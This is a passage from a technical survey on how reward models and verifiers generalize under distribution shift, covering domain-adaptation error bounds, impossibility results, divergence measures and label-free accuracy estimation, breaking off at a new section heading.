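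The bound still holds because the joint error, $\lambda$, is 1. Every model is right about each pair in one setting and wrong in the other, so its two errors add up to 1. If the raters reverse their choices on only a share $q$ of the pairs, $\lambda$ is at least $q$. Only $\lambda$ reflects a change in the raters' standard, like the one between helpfulness and harmlessness in the experiments of Bai and colleagues, so a team that computes just the other two terms would miss it.

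Measuring $\lambda$ requires a model that does well in both settings, and showing that it does well on the target requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source model. They ignored the term in their experiments on product reviews, which seems reasonable because praise for a book and praise for a frying pan use many of the same words. Ignoring it would also be fairly reasonable for a verifier that checks arithmetic in two languages, but much riskier for a reward model that judges tact or humour.

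Replacing the divergence with another measure usually doesn't solve this problem. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020), by Redko, Morvant and colleagues, lists 24 groups of bounds and marks 16 as containing a term that can't be estimated.

Noisy labels make $\lambda$ large even when the standard stays the same. If each rater finds the truly better response 77% of the time, as in the earlier example of the noise ceiling, a perfect reward model has an error of 0.23 against a single rater's labels. With no shift at all, $\lambda$ is then $0.23 + 0.23$, and the bound is

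$$0.23 + 0 + 0.46 = 0.69.$$

The theory therefore guarantees only 31% accuracy for a perfect reward model deployed in the same context it was trained in. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, in general, standard guarantees allow three times the best achievable error even when source and target coincide. Labels from a panel of trusted judges would reduce the noise and so tighten the bound, but most preference data isn't labeled that way.

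Some training methods, like the one in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, reduce the divergence directly by making the network represent source and target text alike. This can help, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward model will generalize, because the training can also raise the joint error $\lambda$. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) explain in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* that two groups found this independently, one of which showed that $\lambda$ increases whenever the new representation loses information. For example, if the representation drops whatever distinguishes a polite Turkish response from a rude one, no reward model built on it can accurately predict the preferences of raters who care about politeness.

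The other group showed that alignment can increase the target error when the proportion of each label differs greatly between the two settings. This shouldn't affect pairwise judgments, since a team can shuffle the order of the responses so that the first one wins half the time in both settings. It could affect a verifier moved from a subject where most answers are correct to one where most are wrong.

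### Why unlabelled data can't settle every case

The example of the reversed raters also proves that no method can always forecast accuracy correctly from unlabelled target data. A reward model that is 72% accurate with one set of raters is 28% accurate with raters who have the opposite preferences, and a method without target labels must give the same forecast for both. A forecast of 72% is 44 points too high for the second set. A forecast of 50% has the smallest worst-case error, since it is off by 22 points for both sets.

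*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same, is not enough to guarantee generalization. Even if raters rarely reverse themselves, this assumption places no restriction on the judgments in a new language. The English data contain no Turkish pairs, so a single rule can agree with every English judgment and make any choices at all in Turkish.

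Also assuming a low joint error doesn't make the forecast reliable. Suppose the more accurate response in the English data is always the longer one too, so a reward model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length both fit that data perfectly. In the Turkish data, accuracy and length often conflict. Whichever of the two Turkish raters prefer, one of these models is perfect in both languages, so $\lambda$ is 0. The English data and the unlabelled text are the same in both cases, so the team can't tell whether its own model learned to reward what Turkish raters prefer.

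Ben-David and colleagues prove that, even under covariate shift, a guarantee needs both a small divergence and a low joint error. They also warn against the popular remedy of reweighting the source data to resemble the unlabelled target. They construct pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the model on one task and ruins it on the other. Driss and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it uses target labels to set the weights.

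Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, and the number of labelled source examples needed falls back to its usual level.

All these proofs concern the worst case, whereas real raters don't try to make a method fail. The proofs rule out a method that works on every shift, but not one that works on most of the shifts teams encounter in practice. Such a method has to assume something about those shifts, and it is much easier to trust if the assumption is explicit.

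Target labels remove the impossibility, and the 2010 theory gives a rough idea of how many it takes before source data stops helping. Ben-David and colleagues consider training on a weighted mixture of source and target errors. In their approximation, the best weight on the source falls to zero once the number of target labels reaches

$$\frac{v}{A^2},$$

where $A$ is half the divergence plus $\lambda$. With $v = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, this is about 3,130 labels, after which even unlimited source data would make the bound worse. For a new scoring layer on top of 4,096 fixed features with $A = 0.8$, it would be about 6,400. The formula drops constants and assumes the worst, so source judgments may stay useful well beyond that point.

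### Restricting the comparison to plausible models

Later bounds mostly try to shrink the set of models that the divergence has to allow for. An obvious first step is to fix one of the two models, since the team already knows which reward model it wants to use. The discrepancy becomes

$$\text{disc}_h(S,T) = \max_{h' \in H}\big[\varepsilon_T(h,h') - \varepsilon_S(h,h')\big],$$

and the derivation works as before. The absolute value has gone because only extra disagreement on the target can raise the target error. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, develop a family of such measures. In one of their bounds, the middle term is

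$$\sqrt{2\,D_h(T \,\|\, S)},$$

where $D_h$ is a version of KL divergence that counts only differences visible through disagreements with $h$. A value of 0.005 adds 10 points to the bound and a value of 0.02 adds 20. They also have a localized version, which considers only models with low error. But $\lambda$ remains in their bounds, and they acknowledge that it can be very pessimistic.

Holding one model fixed doesn't help much between languages, because the class still contains a copy of it that reverses its choices on Turkish text but performs just as well on English. Excluding that copy requires assuming that the raters' true preferences aren't so contrived.

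Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, make this assumption explicit. They define the disagreement discrepancy of two judges as

$$\Delta(h,h') = \varepsilon_T(h,h') - \varepsilon_S(h,h').$$

If $y^*$ is the true labelling rule, the disagreement between $h$ and $y^*$ is simply the error of $h$, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

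This is an identity and needs no assumption, but $\Delta(h,y^*)$ is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic $h'$, a simple model that agrees with $h$ on the source as much as possible and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

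where hats mark values measured on held-out samples of $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples. There is no $\lambda$, because the assumption about the critic has taken its place.

Suppose the reward model's source error is 0.25, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of source pairs and 20% of target pairs. With 5,000 source pairs, 2,000 target pairs and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $0.25 + 0.17 + 0.055$, or about 0.475. The team could expect at least 52.5% accuracy on the target, which is a weak but non-vacuous guarantee.

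The critic is easy to train for pairwise judgments. One labels each source pair with the reward model's choice and each target pair with the opposite choice, then fits an ordinary logistic regression to the network's internal features. If the critic has to score responses one at a time, as a reward model does, only the difference between the two responses' features affects its choice, so anything they share, such as being in Turkish, cancels out. The critic then can't reverse its preferences just because it recognises the language, so this bound might be less hopeless across languages than the older one. Rosenfeld and Garg tested image classifiers, and nobody seems to have checked this on reward models.

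The tests covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table shows the results for models trained without domain alignment. The second column is the average gap between the method's estimate and the true error, and the third is how often the true error did not exceed the estimate.

| Method | Average gap | True error within the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
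| Critic on the model's class scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| The same without the sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| The most accurate label-free estimate they compared | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The tighter version in the second row isn't much use for a scalar reward model, which gives each response one score. A critic that can only rescale this score either keeps every ordering or reverses them all, so its discrepancy is always 0. The team would have to use the internal features, where the bound always held but was 28 points too high on average. A bound that loose can still be useful for image classifiers with dozens of classes. But with only two choices, a reward model with a true error of 0.30 would get a bound of 0.58, which is higher than the 0.50 error of random guessing.

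The assumption is also doubtful in some predictable cases. If a network has learned to represent source and target alike, no critic can have much discrepancy, regardless of the raters' judgments. With such networks, the bound from class scores held only 75% of the time. The assumption fails completely when the inputs are identical and the raters reverse their judgments, because every critic then has a discrepancy of 0. Rosenfeld and Garg also assume that the target was not chosen to fool the model. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning choose responses for their high scores, so a bound computed on ordinary Turkish responses may not apply to the ones the system finally produces.

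In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in how the critic is trained. With more than two classes, minimizing the training loss can produce the wrong critic even with unlimited data. This makes the discrepancy look too small and the bound too optimistic. The problem doesn't arise with two classes, so pairwise judgments are unaffected. But when they repeated the image experiments, the bounds failed more often than the guarantee allows at small values of $\delta$, even with a corrected loss. Setting $\delta = 0.01$ therefore may not limit the risk of failure to 1%.

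### Methods that may decline to certify

Another response to the impossibility results is to let the learner reject some targets. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either returns a model or rejects the target. With high probability, any model it returns must have low error on the target (soundness), and it must accept the target if the source and target inputs have the same distribution (completeness). Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by rejecting everything.

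Their general method compares the moments of the source and target, which are averages of products of the input features. It rejects the target if any moment up to some degree differs too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign to predict the target labels. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, whose average depends only on the moments. If enough moments match, two polynomial models that are close on the source must also be close on the target. This controls the same quantity as the divergence without a search over every pair of models.

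However, the number of moments grows quickly. With 1,000 features, there are about 42 billion up to degree four. The efficient algorithms also need the source data to have a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and they cover simple models like linear separators and decision trees. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to networks with one hidden layer, which are still much simpler than language models.

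Completeness also guarantees little when the language changes. It requires the learner to accept a target only when its inputs match the source, so a learner trained on English can reject every Turkish dataset and still satisfy it. A tolerant version, which *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) develops further, also requires the learner to accept targets that differ slightly, but Turkish differs more than slightly from English. Completeness also requires the learner to accept a target with identical inputs and raters whose preferences are reversed. Soundness then guarantees only an error proportional to $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is 1 in that case. Klivans and colleagues prove that no such learner can avoid this dependence on $\lambda$.

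Rejecting a whole language is excessive if the reward model judges most Turkish conversations well. A finer-grained learner refuses individual examples instead. It may refuse only a small share of source examples, and it must accept and misjudge only a small share of all target examples. Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) that this learner is as hard to build as the coarse one, which accepts or rejects the whole target, if the labels follow a rule in the class and nothing is assumed about the source distribution. When the coarse learner rejects a target, it has detected a difference between the target and the source. Their construction strengthens this signal until it divides the inputs into regions, then refuses the regions that contain almost only target examples.

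Because of the equivalence, known obstacles to the finer kind also apply to the coarse kind. Even for linear separators, an efficient algorithm that works for every source distribution would solve a problem that has been open for decades. Klivans and colleagues also found a way around this for linear separators by letting the learner request labels for examples of its choice before it sees the target. A team training a reward model could do something similar by paying raters to compare responses the team has written for the purpose, but the proof doesn't cover a case this complicated.

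The refinement by Stavropoulos, from November 2026, makes the guarantee itself less wasteful. It asks for a model $h$ whose disagreement with every $f$ in the class, measured on the target, is at most the error of $f$ on the source, plus a small amount $\eta$. One can check this without target labels. Applying it to the best joint model $h^*$ gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_T(h,h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*) \leq \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \eta + \varepsilon_T(h^*) = \lambda + \eta.$$

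The bound no longer has a separate source-error term. In the example with noisy raters and no shift, it falls from 0.69 to 0.46, which is below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

An ordinary reward model doesn't get this improvement, because it always picks the response it scores higher, and the condition limits how often that choice can be correct. If the class contains both the perfect model and its exact reverse, a model that meets the condition with $\eta = 0$ must pick the truly better response on only 77% of pairs, the same rate as the raters. Its actual error against their labels is then about 0.35, compared with 0.23 for the perfect reward model, whose guarantee is still 0.69. Stavropoulos cites a method for making such models more accurate, but it works on the source distribution and needs source labels, so it doesn't reduce $\lambda$ on a new target.

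## How well divergence predicts observed losses of accuracy

The divergence in a bound can help predict losses of accuracy even when the bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee. For example, half the divergence might be around 0.9 for every target a team considers, which is too large for a useful bound, but accuracy might still fall most where the divergence is largest. Researchers have tested this relationship much more thoroughly on ordinary language tasks than on reward models.

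### Comparing word frequencies

The simplest divergences need only word counts. Let $A$ and $B$ be the word frequencies in the source and target texts, and let $M$ be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(A \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(B \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(A \,\|\, M) = \sum_w A(w)\log_2\frac{A(w)}{M(w)}.$$

Suppose the only two words are "refund" and "delay". In the source, 80% of the words are "refund" and 20% are "delay". In the target, 40% are "refund" and 60% are "delay". The average distribution is 60% "refund" and 40% "delay". The two KL terms are 0.132 and 0.117 bits, and the divergence is their mean, about 0.125 bits. It would be 0 for identical frequencies and 1 bit for texts with no words in common.

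English and Turkish share few words, so their divergence is close to 1 whatever the texts are about. The measure also ignores word order. "The first answer is better than the second" has the same word counts as "the second answer is better than the first".

### Twelve measures on three tasks

In *Domain Divergences* (2020), Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues compared 12 divergence measures on 130 moves between kinds of English text, such as from emails to reviews. They left out moves between languages, which they think need different measures. For each move, they trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the first kind of text and measured its source drop on the second. The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with that drop.

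| Measure | Tagging parts of speech | Finding names | Judging sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Domain classifier | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| MMD-RQ | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

The Rényi divergence here is almost the same as KL divergence. The domain classifier is the estimate from the previous section, and MMD-RQ compares averages of the network's internal vectors. A different measure did best on each task, but Jensen-Shannon was always within 0.07 of the best. Cosine distance is popular but did badly.

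The order of the leading measures isn't reliable. The sentiment task had five kinds of review, which gives only 20 moves. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval around 0.709 would run from about 0.39 to 0.88. Picking the best of 12 measures after seeing the results also makes it look better than it is. Still, most of the measures had clearly positive correlations on all three tasks, so divergence gives some information about the drop in accuracy. A linear correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variance, and one of 0.41 for about a sixth.

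Kashyap and colleagues also found that, by most measures, the datasets were not separate kinds of text, because many texts were closer to another dataset than to their own. A team's "English conversations" may likewise contain several kinds of conversation, some much closer to the target than the average distance suggests. The study assumed that the labelling rule stays the same, so its results don't apply to targets where raters use a different standard.

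### The difficulty of the target

Calderon and colleagues tested Jensen-Shannon divergence on a larger scale, with seven tasks, 21 models and over 14,000 shifts. Each task had five or six domains, such as book reviews and software reviews, so there are 180 distinct moves from one domain to another across all the tasks. Most of the shifts repeat these moves with different models and settings. Since the divergence is the same in both directions, there are only 90 distinct distances.

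The table gives their average results for fine-tuned models. The last three columns are rank correlations, and "difficulty" is the in-domain difference, $SS - TT$.

| Task | Average divergence | Average drop | Divergence and source drop | Divergence and target drop | Difficulty and source drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.23 | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Inference | 0.32 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
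| Sentiment by aspect | 0.27 | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Question answering | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Question writing | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Summarization | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Title writing | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

Divergence predicted source drop fairly well only on the two sentiment tasks, which also had the largest average drops. On tasks where models lose half a point on average, there isn't much to predict. The ordinary sentiment task also mixes five kinds of Amazon product review with airline reviews, so its correlations may come largely from the airline reviews being unlike the rest.

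A given divergence also doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of accuracy. Question writing and sentiment by aspect have the same average divergence, but the average drop is 0.17 points on one and 23 on the other. The two tasks use different scoring scales, but that can hardly explain such a gap. A team that measured a divergence of 0.27 for its own data could not convert it into a loss of accuracy without transfer measurements on the same task.

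For few-shot models, which are given a few examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, nearly all the correlations are close to zero. They range from −0.04 to 0.20 for source drop and from −0.08 to 0.26 for target drop. This may be partly because prompt examples make a model depend less on the source domain than fine-tuning does. But the few-shot tests covered only three domains per task, so each correlation is based on six moves and three distances, which is very little evidence.

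Pretraining seems to weaken the link between divergence and performance in translation too. *EnSiTa* (2026), a translation benchmark in three languages, reports a correlation of −0.56 between Jensen-Shannon divergence and translation quality outside the training domain for a model trained from scratch. The relationship was less visible in pretrained models. Reward models are built on heavily pretrained models, so the results for pretrained models are probably the relevant ones.

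A correlation can even change sign between experiments. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) examines how much a model gains from seeing its fine-tuning data during pretraining. The accuracy of a domain classifier correlated with that gain at 0.90 in one set of experiments and at −0.98 in another. That gain is a different outcome from transfer, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a correlation found in one kind of experiment will hold in another.

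Calderon and colleagues regard the stronger correlation with target drop as a sign that target drop is the better measure of robustness. There is a simpler explanation. When source and target swap places, the divergence $d$ stays the same but the in-domain difference changes sign. Over all moves in both directions, the two therefore have a covariance of exactly zero. Since the source drop is the in-domain difference plus the target drop, it follows that

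$$\mathrm{Cov}(d, SS - ST) = \mathrm{Cov}(d, TT - ST).$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(d, \text{source drop})}{\mathrm{corr}(d, \text{target drop})} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{target drop}}}{\sigma_{\text{source drop}}}.$$

In question writing, the two standard deviations are 0.46 and 2.29. Even a symmetric distance that predicted the target drop perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.20 with the source drop. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for the rank correlations in the table, which show the same pattern.

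A symmetric distance can't predict whether the target is harder than the source, and that difference in difficulty accounts for most of the variation in source drops. KL divergence isn't symmetric and could in principle do better, but in tests by Kashyap and colleagues it did slightly worse than Jensen-Shannon on two tasks and slightly better on one.

The in-domain difference correlates with source drop at 0.51 or more on every task, for both fine-tuned and few-shot models. This is partly arithmetic, because the in-domain difference is one of the two components of source drop. It also can't be used to predict source drop without target labels, because measuring $TT$ requires them.

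In the same experiments, a fine-tuned model's accuracy on its own source data was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the target, with a rank correlation between −0.28 and 0.31. Target accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.95 with the accuracy of a model trained on the target, except in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where it was 0.10. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a sample of labelled target data is essential, and that estimators may perform poorly without one.

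For reward models, part of the difficulty is disagreement among raters, which word frequencies don't measure. If two people judge the same hundred target pairs, the team can roughly estimate that disagreement and directly measure the reward model's accuracy.

### Distance and reward models

No published study seems to have repeated these tests for reward models, with many sources and targets and a divergence for each pair. Some related evidence suggests that closer data is better. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes reward models trained on different preference datasets and tested on UltraFeedback. It measures "connectivity", roughly how well the training comparisons cover the ones in the test. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had reasonably large gaps between scores, but their training data had low connectivity to the test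 data, and they did worse than a model trained on SHP. Coverage is probably a better measure than symmetric distance, because a broad source can cover a narrow target even when the target doesn't cover the source.

*GRAM* (2025) reports a similar result for unlabelled data. Each reward model trained first on 100,000 unlabelled examples and then on 5,000 labelled judgments of summaries. Its accuracy on summaries was 74.7% when the unlabelled examples were also summaries, 71.6% when they were general data that included some summaries, and 67.4% when they came from other domains. Accuracy therefore fell with distance, as a forecast based on distance would predict. But even the most distant data raised accuracy by 10.9 points over the 56.5% achieved without the unlabelled stage, so distance alone isn't a good reason to reject a source.

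Distance can also be misleading when the responses change. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used DPO to train language models with different values of $\beta$, and measured how far their responses were from a reward model's training data, using cosine distance between internal vectors. With every increase in $\beta$, the responses came closer to the training data, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about them, which is usually a sign that the scores are less trustworthy. The paper suggests that the responses had become less varied and were concentrated where the ensemble disagrees.

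A divergence computed from the texts alone also gives the same forecast for every reward model. Lin and colleagues found that scalar and implicit reward models performed about equally on their source but very differently elsewhere, even though the distance between source and target was the same for both.

### What DIAL changes

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* tests whether reducing the distance between source and target raises accuracy. Its method, DIAL, uses labelled source pairs and unlabelled target text. The network turns each prompt and response into a vector, which goes to two small components. One is an ordinary reward head, trained on the source pairs. The other is a critic, trained to score source vectors higher than target vectors.

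The gap between the critic's average outputs for source and target estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If every source vector is at 0, the distance is 3 when every target vector is at 3, and 300 when every target vector is at 300. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 in both cases. Training alternates between updating the critic and adjusting the network to shrink the gap, until the critic can barely distinguish source from target.

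The method comes with a bound,

$$\varepsilon_T \leq \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{1}{2}K\,W_1(S,T),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, $K$ limits how fast the reward can change between nearby texts, and the errors $\varepsilon$ use the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of counting wrong choices. It has no joint-error term, because the proof assumes that one true reward applies in both settings. But a single rule can still reverse its preferences on target text, as the previous section explained, so the bound also needs the true preference to stay the same between nearby source and target texts.

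DIAL was tested in four settings. The first three rows give pairwise accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 66% |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit posts to the original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 73% |
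| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as training on target labels, so it recovered essentially all the accuracy lost on the target language. This is good evidence that differences in representation caused the loss. However, this was possible only because the translations kept the original English preferences, which Korean users might not share.

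The gains don't show that a larger distance means a larger loss. The biggest gain in accuracy came from the third setting, where source and target have the same underlying distribution and differ only because ten examples represent it badly. In the essay setting, most of the gap to a model trained on target labels remained, and a simpler method that used no target text reached 0.562, slightly better than DIAL. The experiments also don't relate the distance before training to the loss of accuracy, which a forecaster would need.

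A toy experiment does suggest that similarity matters. A model had to find the odd one out in a list with four foods from one category and one from another. A model trained on lists of fruit may learn to "choose whatever isn't a fruit", which fails on lists of vegetables. With source labels only, accuracy averaged 31.8% on a new category, compared with 20% for guessing, and DIAL raised it to 55.9%. Transfer without DIAL was best between fruits and vegetables, at 65% and 71% in the two directions, and worst from fruits to snacks, at 9%. Across the ten pairs of categories, the accuracies in the two directions have a correlation of about 0.85. A symmetric distance could therefore have predicted much of the variation here, where every category had the same task and the same number of examples.

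After DIAL has trained a model, the distance between source and target representations can't predict how much accuracy the model will lose on the target, because training makes that distance small whether or not the preferences transferred. Suppose the source task is to pick the vegetable from a list of fruits and the target task is to pick the fruit from a list of vegetables. The network could remove the distance by representing source fruits like target vegetables, yet still learn to pick whatever is not a fruit, which is always wrong on the target. The DIAL paper acknowledges this risk and suggests using more varied target data.

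### Preferences inside and outside the text

A distance between texts can reflect a change in preference only if the change affects the text. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, *RMGAP*, the preferred style varies, and the best of 24 reward models orders only 69.97% of the pairs correctly. Whether this result tests that claim depends partly on how the prompts convey the preferences.

Each of the 1,097 items starts from an ordinary question. Language models write four responses in clearly different styles, which vary on five scales such as formality and technicality. A language model then reads all four and writes a new prompt for each one, describing a situation where that response is the right choice. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 12 for the same four responses.

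A divergence computed on the responses alone is therefore exactly zero between the styles, although the right response changes with the style. A reward model that ignored the prompts and always preferred one style, such as formal answers, would order exactly half of the pairs correctly, because each pair appears once in each direction. The best model scores 20 points higher, and this margin measures how well it follows the prompt.

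The prompts in *RMGAP* contain the preference, so the text can reveal the change. A reward model that fails on it has failed to use information in the prompt. The low accuracy doesn't show whether the distance between prompts would have predicted the failure.

A large distance between prompts may not mean that the preferred response has changed, because paraphrasing also changes a prompt's words but leaves the preference the same. Even the reward model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked all four responses the same way across all three versions of a prompt only 57.95% of the time. One could compare the distances between paraphrases with the distances between prompts that call for different styles. If the two ranges overlapped heavily, a large distance would be little evidence of a changed preference.

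In *Personalized RewardBench*, by contrast, Ma and colleagues normally withhold the user's profile from the reward model. Two users who want different answers could therefore send identical prompts, and the distance between those prompts would be zero. The best accuracy in any of the benchmark's three subject areas was 75.94%, but accuracy was nearly perfect when the judge received the user's actual criteria. Models did better with these hidden preferences than with the stated ones in *RMGAP*, partly because the rejected responses were also slightly less relevant and helpful in general. A reward model could often choose correctly without knowing anything about the user, so accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to how much of the preference is in the text.

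Comparisons between existing preference datasets can't separate these effects. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) notes that its datasets differ in their prompts, the style and source of their responses, and the rules their labellers followed, so no single difference explains the loss of accuracy. *TPO* (2026) offers a way to change only the standard for judging responses. It scores responses for several emotions, chooses training pairs with a mixing weight of 0.2, and then changes the weight to 0.8 for testing, which shifts the preferred emotion from fear towards anger. Even with the same prompts, the preferred responses would differ. A divergence between the two sets could detect that, but identifying the responses preferred in the target context requires target labels.

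## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled target data

A distance between texts gives the same forecast for every reward model. To get a forecast for a particular model, a team can run it on unlabelled target examples and look at the scores. If the two responses in a pair usually got clearly different scores in English but often get nearly equal scores in Turkish, the model is probably making more mistakes in Turkish. Several methods turn such score differences into an accuracy estimate, but they all have to assume something about the shift, because unlabelled data can't show whether the raters' standard has changed.

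Importance weighting illustrates such an assumption. Suppose 80% of the source pairs are about cooking, where the reward model is 85% accurate, and 20% are about law, where it is 60% accurate. Its source accuracy is 80%. If half the target pairs are about law, reweighting the source results gives an estimate of 72.5%. This is correct if the model's accuracy on each subject is the same in the target data as in the source data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most label-free estimates likewise assume that the labelling rule stays the same. Importance weighting also needs source examples that resemble the target ones, so it cannot estimate accuracy on Turkish conversations from English ones.

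### Thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. A reward model's confidence in a choice depends only on the margin, which is the gap between the two responses' scores. Suppose the reward model is 80% accurate on held-out source pairs. The method sets a threshold so that 20% of the source margins fall below it, matching the 20% error rate. If 35% of the margins on unlabelled target pairs fall below the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 65%.

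The method counts every pair below the threshold as wrong and every pair above it as right. Some pairs are miscounted in each direction, but these errors can cancel. Suppose 40% of the source pairs are hard. The reward model orders half of these correctly, and their margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 60% are easy, with margins above 1, and it orders them all correctly. Source accuracy is then 80%, and the threshold is 0.5. If 70% of the target pairs are hard and the reward model behaves the same way on each type of pair, 35% of all target margins fall below 0.5. The method therefore predicts 65% accuracy, which matches the true accuracy.

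Garg and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean probability the model assigns to its own choices. Difference of confidences starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
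|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Toxic comments about different demographic groups | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| New photographs of the same kinds of object | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in each row, but its error nearly tripled when the photographs showed subtypes absent from training. A new language or subject is probably more like that shift than the Amazon one.

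### Overconfidence on the target

In the example with hard and easy pairs, suppose the reward model's margins on the hard target pairs double, so they are spread between 0 and 2. The order of every pair stays the same, so the true accuracy is still 65%. But only a quarter of the hard pairs now fall below 0.5, which is 17.5% of all pairs, so the method predicts 82.5%. The team would expect an improvement when accuracy had fallen by 15 points. If the margins had halved instead, every hard pair would fall below the threshold and the method would predict 30%.

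Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for overconfidence, can't help here. It divides all the scores by one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on the source data. This shrinks the threshold and the margins by the same factor, so the same pairs fall below the threshold. Garg and colleagues point out that this holds for any task with two possible answers.

Reward models can become overconfident in new settings. In LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment, unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. Unfamiliar responses also made calibration worse, while unfamiliar prompts improved it. The experiment measured calibration by expected calibration error, which groups the choices by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

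| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

If the reward model was overconfident at every level of confidence, these figures imply that its average confidence was about 87% on the English originals and 86% with translated responses. Difference of confidences would then predict an accuracy drop of about one point, when the actual drop was 6.6 points.

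Calibration also doesn't worsen steadily as the shift grows. LeVine and colleagues created shifts of different sizes by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. When responses were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. When they were severely garbled, confidence fell to match accuracy, and calibration was better than on the original text. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence is well calibrated but useless. Translated text behaved like text with about 15% of its words altered, a level at which the model was overconfident.

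Garbling the prompts hardly changed calibration, and even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The reward model may have scored the summaries mostly without using the text they summarized. A human preference between two summaries may also no longer apply once both are nonsense.

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) found something similar with music. Its reward model learned from machine-generated labels and was tested on people's real preferences. As training continued, the loss on the real preferences rose substantially while accuracy changed much less, which means the model was becoming more confident in its mistakes. Training on slightly softened labels reduced the problem. Still, two versions of a reward model that order pairs about equally well can have very different confidence, so confidence-based estimates of their accuracy may differ.

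### Learning to predict correctness

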